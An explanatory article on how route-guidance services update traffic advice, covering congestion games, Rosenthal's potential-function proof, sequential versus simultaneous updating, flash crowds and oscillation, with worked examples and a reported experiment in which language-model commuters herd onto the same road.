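# Updating route advice all at once or at random: when congested traffic settles, oscillates or recovers from disruption

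## What is being updated, and what does it mean for traffic to settle?

Route guidance services such as Google Maps and Apple Maps collect data on current traffic, estimate how long each route will take and recommend one to each user. If a service sends many drivers down the same quick road, the road fills up and stops being quick, which traffic researchers call the flash crowd effect. So when a service advises one driver, it has to account for what its other users will do. It also has to decide whether to update advice for one driver at a time, for everyone together, or for a random share of drivers in each round. A round is one cycle of reading traffic conditions and issuing advice.

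The mathematics comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Drivers on a road network play a congestion game. Each player picks a set of resources, here roads, and a road takes longer to drive as more players pick it. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973. By then, traffic engineers had spent two decades on the same problem, trying to predict which roads people would use.

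### Roads, routes and travel times

A model of route choice starts with a map of intersections joined by roads. Every driver has an origin and a destination, together called an origin-destination pair, and a list of routes that connect the two. A route is a chain of roads, and its travel time is the sum of the travel times on its roads. Drivers with different origins and destinations still slow each other down wherever their routes share a road.

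Travel time on a road rises with flow, the amount of traffic using it. The usual formula carries the name of the US Bureau of Public Roads:

travel time = t(1 + η(f/k)^ζ)

Here t is the free-flow time, meaning the time on an empty road; f is the flow; and k is the road's capacity. The number η (eta) sets how much delay a road suffers when flow equals capacity, and ζ (zeta) sets how sharply the delay grows. Yang, Lei and Zhu (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive-Compatible Navigational Route Recommendations in Urban Transportation Networks*, use η = 0.15 and ζ = 4, which they describe as often recommended. With those values a road at half its capacity is less than 1 percent slower than an empty one. At capacity it is 15 percent slower, and at twice its capacity a trip takes 3.4 times as long. (Capacity in this formula is a reference point and not a hard limit.)

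The formula makes the travel time on a road depend only on that road's own flow, although traffic on cross streets and in the opposite lanes matters too, as *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) points out. It also assumes that a given flow produces a given travel time at once, so it cannot represent a queue that builds up over twenty minutes and takes an hour to clear. Results about rounds of advice therefore usually assume that traffic has fully responded to one round before the next begins.

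Most of the questions about timing arise even on a small network. Two identical roads, A and B, join the same two places, and 100 drivers choose between them. Each road takes 10 + 0.1 × (cars on the road) minutes, which is the formula above with t = 10, k = 100 and both η and ζ equal to 1.

| Cars on A / B | Time on A (min) | Time on B (min) | Average time (min) | Average excess over the quicker road (min) |
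|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 60 / 40 | 16 | 14 | 15.2 | 1.2 |
| 80 / 20 | 18 | 12 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 100 / 0 | 20 | 10 (empty) | 20 | 10 |

The sensible split is 50/50, but a service that reacts only to current travel times may not reach it, or may not stay there if it does.

### Kinds of player

Models differ in what they take a driver to be. The most literal models have a finite number of drivers, each taking one route. Jacquot and Wan (2018), in *Routing Game on Parallel Networks*, call this version "atomic unsplittable". They distinguish it from games in which each of a finite number of players can split a load over several routes, as a haulage firm might with its lorries. They also distinguish it from "nonatomic" games, which have a continuum of drivers, so that the 100 cars become something like 100 litres of fluid. No single driver's switch then changes anybody's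 travel time, which makes the mathematics much smoother.

A service can also give a driver probabilities, say 0.7 for road A and 0.3 for road B, and then draw the recommendation at random. Game theorists call such a mix of routes a mixed strategy. Yang and colleagues study this kind of advice, but they simplify by calculating the time on a road at its expected flow instead of averaging the time over the random flows. If each of 100 drivers tosses a coin to choose between two roads, the average of the fourth power of the flow on a road is about 6 percent higher than the fourth power of the average flow, so with ζ = 4 the simplification slightly understates the delay. In effect, it treats each randomising driver as one of Jacquot and Wan's splittable players, with a single car spread over several routes.

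The choice of player matters little when there are many drivers. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, proved that as drivers become more numerous and each becomes a smaller part of the traffic, the flows in all equilibria of the finite model approach those of the continuum model. With few drivers, the two models can give different flows. *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (2020) contains a small example with a total demand of four, in which negligible drivers divide into √2 and 4 − √2. The equilibria with finite drivers give a different split, even after averaging over the drivers' random choices.

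### Best response and equilibrium

A driver's best response is the route, or mix of routes, that gives that driver the lowest cost while everyone else's choice stays fixed. Traffic is at a Nash equilibrium when every driver is using a best response, so nobody can gain by changing route alone. On the two roads, a 50/50 split is an equilibrium because a driver who leaves A for B becomes the 51st car there and takes 15.1 minutes instead of 15. A 51/49 split is not an equilibrium, because a driver on the fuller road can cut their trip from 15.1 minutes to 15 by switching.

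*Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (Wardrop, 1952) proposed the equilibrium criterion used when each driver has a negligible effect on travel times: all routes in use between two places take the same time, and no unused route would be quicker. Correa and Stier-Moses write this as a condition that every route carrying traffic must have the lowest cost of any route for the same origin-destination pair. The Nash condition is slightly looser. With 101 drivers on the two roads, a split of 51/50 is a Nash equilibrium even though the roads take 15.1 and 15.0 minutes, because a driver who switched to the quicker road would raise its time to 15.1 minutes.

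Yang and colleagues' shortcut can make it best for a driver to randomise between routes even when one is faster on average. Suppose the other 99 drivers put an expected 50 cars on A and 49 on B. A driver who minimises true expected time should take B with certainty, because joining B means 15.0 minutes on average and joining A means 15.1. In Yang and colleagues' formulation, a driver who takes A with probability p adds only p of a car to A, so the calculated travel time is lowest at p = 1/4. Once the imbalance reaches two cars, the best response in both models is to take B with certainty.

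An equilibrium also need not be unique. Cominetti and colleagues describe a five-road network with a cross-link where two drivers have two possible equilibria. In one, both take the zigzag route over the cross-link, and each has a travel time of 2. In the other, they take separate routes, and each has a travel time of 3/2. The faster equilibrium disappears once there are three drivers.

### Why a service might aim at equilibrium

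A driver who sees a quicker route than the one the service recommends may well take it, and the service's plan for everybody else then rests on a false assumption. At an equilibrium, no driver gains by ignoring the advice as long as the others follow it. Yang and colleagues call this requirement incentive compatibility and build their system around it. They also allow for drivers who don't use the service and choose routes by their own habits.

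Equilibrium does not always minimise total travel time, though it does on the two identical roads, where both call for a 50/50 split. If road B instead always takes 15 minutes, however many cars use it, drivers still settle at 50/50, because A also takes 15 minutes with 50 cars. But total time is lowest with only 25 cars on A. Those 25 drivers take 12.5 minutes and the other 75 still take 15, so the average falls to 14.375 minutes and no one is worse off. However, each of the 75 drivers on B could save 2.4 minutes by moving to A, so a service that wanted to keep them on B would need to use tolls, rely on their goodwill or conceal the faster route.

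Wardrop drew the same distinction. Besides equal journey times, he considered minimizing the average journey time, and in a made-up case with three routes he found the advantage of doing so "not very great". It can be much greater, as in an example from Correa and Stier-Moses with one unit of traffic and two roads. One road always takes time 1 and the other takes f^n, where f is the share of traffic using it. At equilibrium all traffic uses the second road and total time is 1. If n = 1, the best split is half and half, with a total of 3/4. If n = 4, the power in the usual road formula, the lowest total is about 0.47, and as n grows it falls towards zero. For travel times that rise linearly with flow, Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that total travel time at equilibrium is never more than 4/3 of the minimum on any network, a limit the n = 1 example reaches.

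In practice, the alternative to equilibrium advice is often cruder than the optimum. The *Traffic Assignment Manual for Application with a Large High Speed Computer* (1964), from the Bureau of Public Roads, describes an "all-or-nothing" procedure that puts every trip between two zones on the single quickest path. Yang and colleagues simulated a service that gives live advice in much the same way. For 60 users on a small network in steady conditions, total travel time was 2,264.8 units under shortest-route advice and 2,022.5 at equilibrium, a saving of 11 percent. Choosing routes at random gave 2,076.7, so more than three quarters of the gain came from not sending everyone the same way, and the strategic calculation supplied the rest. This is only one network with invented demand, but it suggests that the main danger is giving everyone the same route.

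### Whom the service updates, and when

Wardrop wrote that traffic might tend to "settle down" into equilibrium, but he didn't describe how. Any description of that process has to specify a schedule for updating routes.

Under the sequential schedule, the service updates one driver's advice per round. Penna and Viennot (2016), in *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games*, describe the standard form, in which one player revises while the others stay put. Convergence proofs for this form rely on a potential function, a single number for the whole network that changes by exactly as much as the moving driver's own cost. The schedule is still sequential if the next driver is chosen at random, as in one version in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (2021), because only one driver moves at a time.

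The parallel schedule updates every driver's advice in every round, using the same traffic data. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) formally defines this as each player best-responding to what all the players did in the previous round. Because no player's response accounts for the responses others are making at the same moment, traffic can start to oscillate, swinging repeatedly between routes.

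Under the random schedule, each driver's advice changes in a round with a fixed probability π, called the update share, independently of the others. Yang and colleagues consider this schedule because, in practice, not all users receive traffic data at the same moment. Their simulations use π = 0.5, so about half the users update each round. A very small π makes the random schedule similar, but not identical, to the sequential one. With 100 drivers and π = 0.01, one driver updates per round on average, but nobody updates in 37 percent of rounds, and two or more do in 26 percent.

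The schedule determines which drivers update, and the step size α determines how far each one moves. A full best response is the extreme case, where a driver switches straight to the best route available. Yang and colleagues' service instead shifts each driver's route probabilities part of the way in the direction that lowers that driver's cost, then corrects them so that they are still valid probabilities. A "parallel update" in their sense can therefore be a much smaller change than a simultaneous best response, and results about one don't automatically apply to the other.

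### What counts as settled

In the most literal sense, traffic settles when the advice stops changing. If every driver makes a full best response in every round and the pattern of routes repeats from one round to the next, then every driver was already playing a best response, and the pattern is a Nash equilibrium. This argument fails if some drivers had no chance to respond. Under the random schedule with π = 0.01, the advice does not change in at least 37 percent of rounds simply because the service picked nobody. The argument also fails in practice if the step size shrinks quickly towards zero, because the advice can then stop changing almost anywhere.

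Road flows may settle while the advice keeps changing. If one driver moves from A to B in every round and another moves from B to A, the split stays at 50/50. There are about 10^29 ways to choose which 50 of 100 drivers take road A, and every one of them is an equilibrium with the same flows. Correa and Stier-Moses note that on larger networks, too, if travel times strictly increase with flow, there is only one set of equilibrium road flows, but many combinations of routes can produce it. *Network Models of Route Choice*, an article from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, mentions practical networks with more than ten thousand nodes and links and a billion routes in use.

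When advice consists of probabilities, the opposite can happen, with traffic varying while the advice stays fixed. If every driver is told "half A, half B" in every round, the number of cars on A will still vary from round to round with a standard deviation of 5. A 55/45 split, with one road taking a minute longer than the other, would not be unusual. Real roads behave somewhat like this. Cominetti and colleagues plot counts from a road in Dublin on Thursday mornings over two years, and the week-to-week scatter is close to what chance alone would produce. When drivers randomise, it makes more sense to ask whether the expected flows settle.

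A test based on travel times is more forgiving than one based on flows. Correa and Stier-Moses describe a measure called the gap, the amount by which travel times on current routes exceed those on the shortest ones. Algorithms that compute equilibria commonly stop once the gap falls below a threshold. The last column of the table above shows a gap of this kind. A small gap does not guarantee that flows are near equilibrium, because travel time hardly depends on flow on lightly used roads. If the two roads in the earlier example have η = 0.15 and ζ = 4, with everything else unchanged, a 60/40 split produces a difference of only nine seconds, compared with two minutes in the straight-line version. On overloaded roads, travel time depends strongly on flow. At twice capacity, extra traffic equal to 1 percent of capacity adds nearly 5 percent of the free-flow time.

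The gap probably matters most to a driver deciding whether to obey the app, since few people will change route to save nine seconds. A planner also needs the flows to settle. *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling*, guidance from the British Department for Transport, treats equilibrium as the normal method for large congested networks and warns that models which stop too far short of convergence are likely to give unstable and unreliable forecasts.

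## Why does changing one driver's route at a time reach equilibrium?

When a driver moves to a quicker route, travel times change for other drivers too, and some of them end up worse off. A driver who leaves road A for B might push someone else from B onto C, and the knock-on effects might eventually lead back to A, so it is not obvious that the moves ever end. *Synergistic Traffic Assignment* (2025) describes two possible outcomes when drivers switch to their best responses one at a time: traffic reaches an equilibrium, or it keeps repeating a sequence of route patterns, known as a best-response cycle. These are the only outcomes because there are finitely many ways to assign drivers to routes. Rosenthal proved that such a cycle is impossible in a congestion game.

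### Rosenthal's proof

The proof rests on a potential function, Φ, which Fanelli, Moscardelli and Skopalik (2011), in *On the Impact of Fair Best Response Dynamics*, write in this form:

Φ = sum over all roads e of [f_e(1) + f_e(2) + … + f_e(n_e)]

Here n_e is the number of cars on road e, and f_e(j) is the travel time on that road when it carries j cars. Each road contributes the sum of its travel times with one car, two cars, and so on up to the number it carries now.

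Suppose one driver switches routes and everyone else stays put. Roads on both the old and new routes carry as many cars as before, so their sums stay the same. Each road the driver leaves drops from n_e cars to n_e − 1, and its sum loses the last term, f_e(n_e), which is the time the driver was spending there. Each road the driver joins gains the term f_e(n_e + 1), which is the time the driver will now spend there. Φ therefore changes by the driver's new travel time minus the old one, without including the effects on other drivers' travel times.

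If drivers switch only when they save time, Φ falls with every switch, so no pattern of routes can occur twice. There are finitely many patterns, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only when no driver would save time by switching alone. That is a Nash equilibrium, so the argument also proves that one exists.

To reach equilibrium this way, only one driver may switch at a time, everyone on a road must face the same travel time, and that time must depend only on how many cars are on the road. Drivers can take turns in any order, as long as one who would gain by switching eventually gets a turn. Each driver who switches needs only a quicker route, not the best one, and travel times don't have to rise with traffic.

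On the two identical roads from the earlier example, where each takes 10 + 0.1 × (cars on the road) minutes, traffic gets from 60/40 to 50/50 in ten moves:

| Move | Cars on A / B afterwards | Mover's time before and after (min) | Saving (min) | Φ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 / 40 | – | – | 1,265.0 |
| 1 | 59 / 41 | 16.0 → 14.1 | 1.9 | 1,263.1 |
| 2 | 58 / 42 | 15.9 → 14.2 | 1.7 | 1,261.4 |
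| … | … | … | … | … |
| 9 | 51 / 49 | 15.2 → 14.9 | 0.3 | 1,255.1 |
| 10 | 50 / 50 | 15.1 → 15.0 | 0.1 | 1,255.0 |

The last move changes the potential by −0.1, exactly the mover's saving. An eleventh move would raise it by 0.1.

The potential Φ differs from the total travel time. Over these ten moves, Φ falls by 10 while total travel time falls by 20 minutes. The two can also move in opposite directions. In the earlier example where road B always takes 15 minutes, the best split has 25 drivers on A. From there, another 24 drivers move to A, one at a time, until switching no longer saves a driver time. These moves lower Φ by 30 but raise total travel time by 57.6 minutes.

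### How many turns it takes

If all 100 drivers start on road A, 50 have to move, so the sequential schedule needs at least 50 rounds. In general, the number of rounds grows at least in proportion to the number of drivers. On parallel roads it grows no faster than that if the service picks only drivers who can gain and sends each to the best road. Fotakis's *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths* extends this result to a wider class of networks, in which every route includes a road that no other route uses.

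If a service can't identify which drivers would gain by switching, it will use some rounds on drivers who wouldn't. Starting from 60/40 and picking drivers at random, it needs about 18 rounds on average to make the ten moves. If it works down a list that begins with the 40 drivers on B, it needs 50 rounds.

These are small numbers, but they grow with the fleet. Suppose 10,000 drivers all start on one of two identical roads and the service updates one of them each minute. The 5,000 necessary moves take three and a half days, long after the trips are over. The service can avoid this by working through the turns on a computer with predicted travel times and sending out only the final routes. *Synergistic Traffic Assignment* treats sequential best response in this way, as a method of computing an equilibrium. The turns then cost computing time, but the result is only as good as the predictions.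 (Letting a random share of drivers reroute together can also be much faster, if the service chooses the share well.)

When each driver uses just one road, there is a general limit on the number of moves. Ackermann and Röglin (2018), in *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics*, credit it to Ieong and colleagues. With n drivers and m roads there are nm possible travel times, one for each road and each number of cars on it. If we sort these times and replace each with its rank, drivers' preferences stay the same, because a quicker road still has a lower rank. The potential calculated from the ranks is at most n × nm, and every improving move lowers it by at least 1, so traffic settles within n²m moves in whatever order drivers take their turns. For the 100 drivers and two roads, the limit is 20,000 moves, which is far more than the 50 they could need but still manageable for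 a computer.

The ranking trick fails when routes consist of several roads, because a route with a lower total time can have a higher total rank. Fanelli and colleagues summarise results by Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, and later by Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking. In some congestion games, including some with travel times that rise linearly, every sequence of improving moves from certain starting patterns is exponentially long in the number of drivers, so choosing a better order of turns doesn't help. Fanelli and colleagues describe one such construction as a set of nested programs, in which each program runs twice as often as the one above it, so a single move at the top sets off a huge number of moves at the bottom. Researchers designed these networks to be as slow as possible, and there is no evidence that real cities resemble them, but they show that changing one driver's route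 at a time isn't guaranteed to reach equilibrium quickly.

### Stopping early

A service might stop rerouting drivers once none can cut their travel time by more than some fraction ε. On the two roads, starting from 60/40, this takes two moves instead of ten if ε is 10 percent, and six if ε is 5 percent.

Chien and Sinclair, in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, proved that this works much more generally when all drivers choose from the same routes. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of drivers and in 1/ε, even in games where reaching an exact equilibrium takes exponentially many steps. They assume that one extra car never multiplies the travel time on a road by more than a fixed factor, which is true of the usual travel-time formula. Tim Roughgarden's textbook, *Twenty Lectures on Algorithmic Game Theory*, covers several versions of the result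 for drivers with a common origin and destination.

When drivers can all use the same routes, their travel times don't drift far apart, because a driver with a much longer trip than another can copy the other's route and save a lot of time. So as long as anyone still wants to move, someone can make a move that reduces the potential by a sizeable share, and there can't be many such moves. But a driver crossing town from north to south can't copy the route of someone going from east to west. Skopalik and Vöcking showed that when drivers have different origins and destinations, even an approximate equilibrium can be as hard to find as an exact one.

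### Who gets a turn, and how often

A service could also settle for a reasonable total travel time instead of requiring equilibrium. *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games* (Awerbuch and colleagues, 2008) took this approach, and Fanelli and colleagues then worked out how evenly turns must be shared among drivers for it to succeed.

They divide the sequence of best responses into blocks of T turns. In each block every driver gets at least one turn and at most β turns, so β measures how unfair the schedule is. A service that repeatedly goes through a fixed list of n drivers has T = n and β = 1. For travel times that rise linearly with traffic, they prove that after T⌈log log n⌉ turns the total travel time is at most a constant times β times the minimum, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.

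The double logarithm grows so slowly that it hardly matters. With base-2 logarithms, it comes to 3 blocks for 100 drivers and 5 for a million. It appears because each block reduces the ratio of total travel time to the minimum possible to roughly the square root of its previous value. The ratio starts at no more than about n, so for a million drivers it would fall from at most about a million to 1,000, then to 32, 5.6 and 2.4.

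With β = 1, the inequalities in the proof give a guarantee that levels off at about 33 times the minimum total travel time, though real networks would presumably do far better. The result is more useful for showing how the guarantee depends on β, and Fanelli and colleagues give a nearly matching lower bound for that dependence. In one of their examples, a small group of drivers gets about √n turns per block while everyone else gets one. Drivers in the small group keep moving onto the other drivers' good routes just before those drivers get their turn, so each of them sees a congested road and avoids it. Total travel time can then stay at least n^(1/4)/log n times the minimum, up to a constant factor, for exponentially many turns.

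This favours working through a list over picking drivers at random. With random picks, it takes 519 rounds on average before all 100 drivers have had a turn, and by then some have had many more turns than others. But if all drivers share the same routes, Fanelli and colleagues proved that T⌈log log n⌉ turns are enough for any β, so fairness no longer matters. Their results also extend to travel times that are polynomials in the flow, which covers the usual formula for road travel times.

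### Drivers who value roads differently

Rosenthal's sums use the same travel time for everyone on a road. If a driver dislikes motorways or minds a toll more than other people do, the service can add that driver's fixed penalty to the potential and the proof still works. But this proof no longer works when drivers differ in how much congestion on a particular road bothers them.

Ackermann and Röglin study a family of games of this kind in which the roads form a ring. In a small version with invented costs, driver 1 can use road 1 or 2, driver 2 can use road 2 or 3, and driver 3 can use road 3 or 1. The first road in each pair costs its driver 10 alone and 25 if shared. The second costs 12 alone and 20 if shared. Starting with driver 2 on road 2 and the other two on road 1, the drivers can take turns like this:

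| Turn | Who moves | Mover's cost | Roads of drivers 1, 2 and 3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1, 2, 1 |
| 1 | Driver 1, to road 2 | 25 → 20 | 2, 2, 1 |
| 2 | Driver 3, to road 3 | 12 → 10 | 2, 2, 3 |
| 3 | Driver 2, to road 3 | 25 → 20 | 2, 3, 3 |
| 4 | Driver 1, to road 1 | 12 → 10 | 1, 3, 3 |
| 5 | Driver 3, to road 1 | 25 → 20 | 1, 3, 1 |
| 6 | Driver 2, to road 2 | 12 → 10 | 1, 2, 1 |

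Every move is a best response, yet after six turns every driver is back on their original route. The drivers' savings over those turns total 21. This example can't have a potential function Φ, because Φ would have to be 21 lower for the same choice of routes.

An equilibrium does exist here. If driver 2 had moved at turn 2 instead of driver 3, each driver would have had a road to themselves and nobody would have wanted to move again. Choosing at random between the drivers who want to move ends the process after two moves on average. Ackermann and Röglin show that on a ring of n roads this average can grow as fast as n², but no faster. They note from earlier work by Igal Milchtaich that random turns reach equilibrium with probability one when each driver uses a single road. Based on simulations, they suspect that this can take longer than any polynomial in the worst case. Milchtaich also found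 networks with multi-road routes and driver-specific costs that have no equilibrium in which each driver sticks to one route, so single-route advice cannot settle on them under any schedule.

### Players who split their traffic

For players who split their load, such as haulage firms, the proof weakens in two ways. A firm can divide its load in infinitely many ways, so there is no finite list of patterns to run out of, and traffic may approach equilibrium without ever arriving. There may also be no potential function. Harks (2026), in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, notes that potentials are generally unavailable once travel times are quadratic in the flow. They do exist when travel times are linear and the same for every player. (With single drivers who choose a route at random, the expected value of Rosenthal's function is still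 a potential, as long as costs are true expected times.)

Suppose two firms each have 50 lorries, and all of them start on road A of two identical roads. If the other firm has y lorries on A, a firm's best response is to put (75 − y)/2 of its own there. Treating lorries as divisible, the first firm cuts its number on A from 50 to 12.5. The second firm then cuts its number from 50 to 31.25, the first moves to 21.9, and the second moves to 26.6. Both approach 25. The total on A goes from 100 to 62.5, 43.8, 53.1 and 48.4. Traffic can therefore overshoot the even split of 50 even when firms update one at a time, though in this example each change in the total is half the size of the last.

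Orda, Rom and Shimkin (1993), in *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks*, proved convergence for two players and two parallel links without using a potential. When one player puts more traffic on a link, the other's best response is to put no more there than before. After the first turns, each player's flow on a given link therefore moves in only one direction, as the two firms' flows do. The flow can't go below zero or above the player's total load, so it converges, and its limit is the equilibrium. Orda, Rom and Shimkin warned that the result does not readily extend to more general cases.

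Mertzios (2009), in *Fast Convergence of Routing Games with Splittable Flows*, extended it to two players on any number of parallel links, and on networks built by joining such pieces in series and in parallel. From the third turn on, each turn reallocates at most a fraction 1 − λ of the traffic that the previous turn did. With linear travel times λ is 1/2, which matches the halving in the example. The number of turns needed before one moves at most ε of traffic is then proportional to log(m/ε), where m is the number of links. But λ depends on the flattest part of the travel-time curve, and the usual road formula with ζ = 4 is flat at zero flow, so λ is zero and the theorem guarantees no particular speed for ordinary roads.

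Convergence is harder to prove for more than two players. In *On the convergence of the best-response algorithm in routing games*, Brun, Prabhu and Seregina (2014) proved that on parallel links a small difference between two starting points dies away as players take turns. Their proof covers two players with a wide class of cost functions, and any number of players when travel times are linear. They conjectured the same for any number of players with reasonably convex travel times. In *The Joint Spectral Radius Approach to the Convergence of Best Response Dynamics*, Brun, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) reported that numerical experiments supported the conjecture but that it was still open in July 2022. They left even the case of many players on two links to future work. On this evidence, convergence under the sequential schedule is plausible but unproved for several large fleets with curved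 travel-time functions.

### Queues and tolls

In a model with queues, a driver's delay depends on who reaches the bottleneck first, and two drivers on the same road can have different travel times, so Rosenthal's sums no longer apply. Satsukawa, Wada and Watling (2021), in *Dynamic system optimal traffic assignment with atomic users*, restore a potential by having each driver minimise marginal social cost, meaning their own travel time plus the extra delay they cause everyone else. When one driver switches routes, that driver's marginal social cost changes by exactly as much as total travel time does, so total travel time is the potential (with a minus sign in their notation, because they maximise utility).

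Drivers would need a reason to care about the delay they cause, and Satsukawa and colleagues consider a toll equal to that delay. When road B always takes 15 minutes, this toll keeps traffic at the best split, because drivers stop moving to A once 25 of them are there. The 26th would face 12.6 minutes of travel plus a toll worth 2.5 minutes, for a total of 15.1 minutes, compared with 15 on B.

In Satsukawa and colleagues' model, one randomly chosen driver reconsiders their route each day. They proved that traffic converges, with probability one, to a state where no single switch can reduce total travel time. If drivers also switch between equally good routes, traffic may keep moving among several such states with the same total. These switches are useful because they can make an improvement possible for another driver.

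The end state can still fall short of the best one. Satsukawa and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 400 drivers and two routes, from different starting points, and total travel time was about 9 percent higher in the worst end state than in the best. Occasional random mistakes let traffic escape from the poorer states. If the mistakes become rarer slowly enough, traffic reaches the best state with a probability that tends to one, but the schedule that guarantees this is logarithmic in time, so it is very slow.

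## Why can updating everyone at once make traffic swing between roads?

Rosenthal's proof allows only one driver to switch at a time. Under the parallel schedule, the service works out each driver's saving as if everyone else were going to stay put, and then moves every driver who stands to gain. On the two identical roads, where each takes 10 + 0.1 × (cars on the road) minutes, a 60/40 start leads to this:

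| Round | Cars on A / B at the reading | Time on A / B (min) | Advice | Time movers expect (min) | Time movers get (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 16 / 14 | 60 drivers move to B | 14.1 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 / 100 | 10 (empty) / 20 | 100 drivers move to A | 10.1 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 / 0 | 20 / 10 (empty) | 100 drivers move to B | 10.1 | 20 |

Round 4 is the same as round 2, and the swings never stop. Everyone takes 20 minutes in every round, compared with 15 at an even split. Yet each instruction is a best response to the last reading, because any driver who moved alone would get the expected time.

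The proof fails here because the later moves raise the potential Φ. Suppose the 60 moves in round 1 happened one after another. The first ten would lower Φ from 1,265 to 1,255, as they did under the sequential schedule. The eleventh would raise it by 0.1, and each later move would raise it by more than the one before. The sixtieth driver would leave an otherwise empty road, where the trip takes 10.1 minutes, for one that takes 20. By then Φ would be 1,505. The service expected each of the 60 drivers to save 1.9 minutes, or 114 minutes in total, but Φ rose by 240.

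Starting closer to balance doesn't prevent the swings unless the split is exactly 50/50. At 51/49, each driver on A can save 0.1 minutes by moving, so all 51 move and the same cycle begins.

Some games settle even when all players switch to their best responses at once. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* proves that two players with many options quickly end up in a two-round cycle, but in simulations, games with three or more players usually reached an equilibrium quickly. Payoffs in those games are drawn at random, so players have no particular reason to rush to the same option, whereas drivers do because a road that is quick for one driver is quick for everyone who can use it.

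### Flash crowds

A single surge of this kind is called a flash crowd. Yang and colleagues simulated one on a network modelled on Sioux Falls, with 100 users and the usual road formula. When the service sent everyone on the route that looked shortest, total travel time was 3,356.4 units, 31 percent more than the 2,571.7 at equilibrium. Random route choice gave 3,033.0. Shortest-route advice did much less harm on their smaller network.

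Preventing a flash crowd can mean asking some drivers not to take the route that looks quickest. Grzybek, Danoy and colleagues (2015) note in *Mitigating flash crowd effect using connected vehicle technology* that their guidance system may occasionally have to offer drivers incentives to follow its advice.

A flash crowd becomes an oscillation when the service responds to the new congestion by redirecting everyone at once again. *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (2020) describes a four-step cycle in which the app gets data about a road only from users who drive on it. A road is underused, and one user happens to take it and reveals that it is quick. The other users then switch to it together and congest it, so the app steers everyone away again. The road can then stay underused until another user tries it by chance, so app users may end up in worse congestion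 than drivers without the app.

### What the swings depend on

In the two-road example, drivers share the same data, all switch roads together, and face longer travel times as a road gets busier. The effect of sharing data depends on how alike the drivers are. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, using two identical roads that take 60 minutes each when traffic splits evenly and 100 minutes when everyone uses the same one. Some of their simulated commuters followed a simple learning rule and usually chose the road they estimated to be quicker. When these commuters knew only their own past travel times, the average imbalance was equivalent to a 56/44 split. When they also saw yesterday's times for both roads, it grew to 94/6 and traffic oscillated.

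The same experiment with 50 copies of a GPT language model shows that drivers can swing together without a shared report. Each copy knew the rules of the game and its own recent trips. In one run, 29 copies took the slower road and 21 took the other. In the next round, all 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, which changed the split to 2/48. Across the runs, 99 percent of the copies changed roads in each round and the average trip took 96 minutes. With only two roads, a commuter who knows the formula can work out the traffic on the other road from their own travel time, so the copies had much the same information and reacted alike. Showing them both roads' times reduced the average to 71 minutes, the opposite of its effect on the simple learners.

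Drivers asked to allow for each other's reactions can still crowd onto one road if they all do so in the same way. When Ezaki and colleagues told the copies which road had been less crowded, trips averaged 64 minutes. When they added a warning that many others would probably switch to that road, nearly all the copies avoided it, so traffic stayed on the other road instead of swinging between the two, and trips averaged 95 minutes. With 47 copies on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes, while a copy that switched alone would have taken 26.4.

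Giving drivers different information can help. In groups of 20 copies, trips averaged 71 minutes when all 20 saw the travel times and 65 minutes when five got the tip and warning instead. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) models a similar approach, in which withholding travel times from some drivers can offset others' overreaction to outdated data. People may also vary somewhat in how they respond to the same information. Twelve groups of 20 human participants stayed close to an even split, whether they saw the travel times or the tip with the warning.

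Full switches overshoot because the service moves 60 drivers when it should move 10. It could avoid this by shifting each driver's route probabilities only slightly, or by updating a suitable random share of drivers.

If travel times didn't depend on traffic, everyone would move to the quicker road once and stay there. When times do rise with traffic, the swings continue forever only if neither road is still the quicker choice when everyone uses it. If road B took 25 minutes when empty, for example, all 100 drivers would settle on A at 20 minutes. How steeply times rise also affects how much time the swings waste. With the usual road formula (η = 0.15 and ζ = 4), all 100 drivers would still swing between the two identical roads, but each trip would take 11.5 minutes instead of 10.1, a loss of 1.4 minutes rather than five.

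### When sharing a road makes it cheaper

Whether simultaneous updates settle can depend on whether a road's cost rises or falls with use. *Synergistic Traffic Assignment* covers travellers who share vehicles, so the cost per person falls as more people use a road. The paper proves that simultaneous best responses then converge if they are "impact-blind", meaning that travellers compare routes at current costs and ignore the effect of their own move.

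The proof uses Rosenthal's potential. When several travellers leave a road, the road's sum in the potential loses one term for each of them. Each traveller expected to save the road's current cost, and because costs fall with use, every lost term is at least as large as that cost. On a road that gains travellers, every new term is at most the current cost they expected to pay. The potential therefore falls by at least the movers' total expected saving, so the moves must eventually stop, as in Rosenthal's proof. The argument works for any group of travellers moving in a round, so it covers sequential, parallel and random schedules.

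With ordinary congestion, both inequalities reverse. The potential can fall by at most the total expected saving, and it can also rise. For contrast, suppose the cost of each of the two roads is instead 20 − 0.1 × (travellers on the road), so that it falls as more people use the road. From a 60/40 split, the 40 travellers on B see a cost of 14 on A against 16 on their own road, and they all move. They expect to save 80 in total, and the potential falls by 240. Everyone now has a cost of 10, and nobody wants to leave A.

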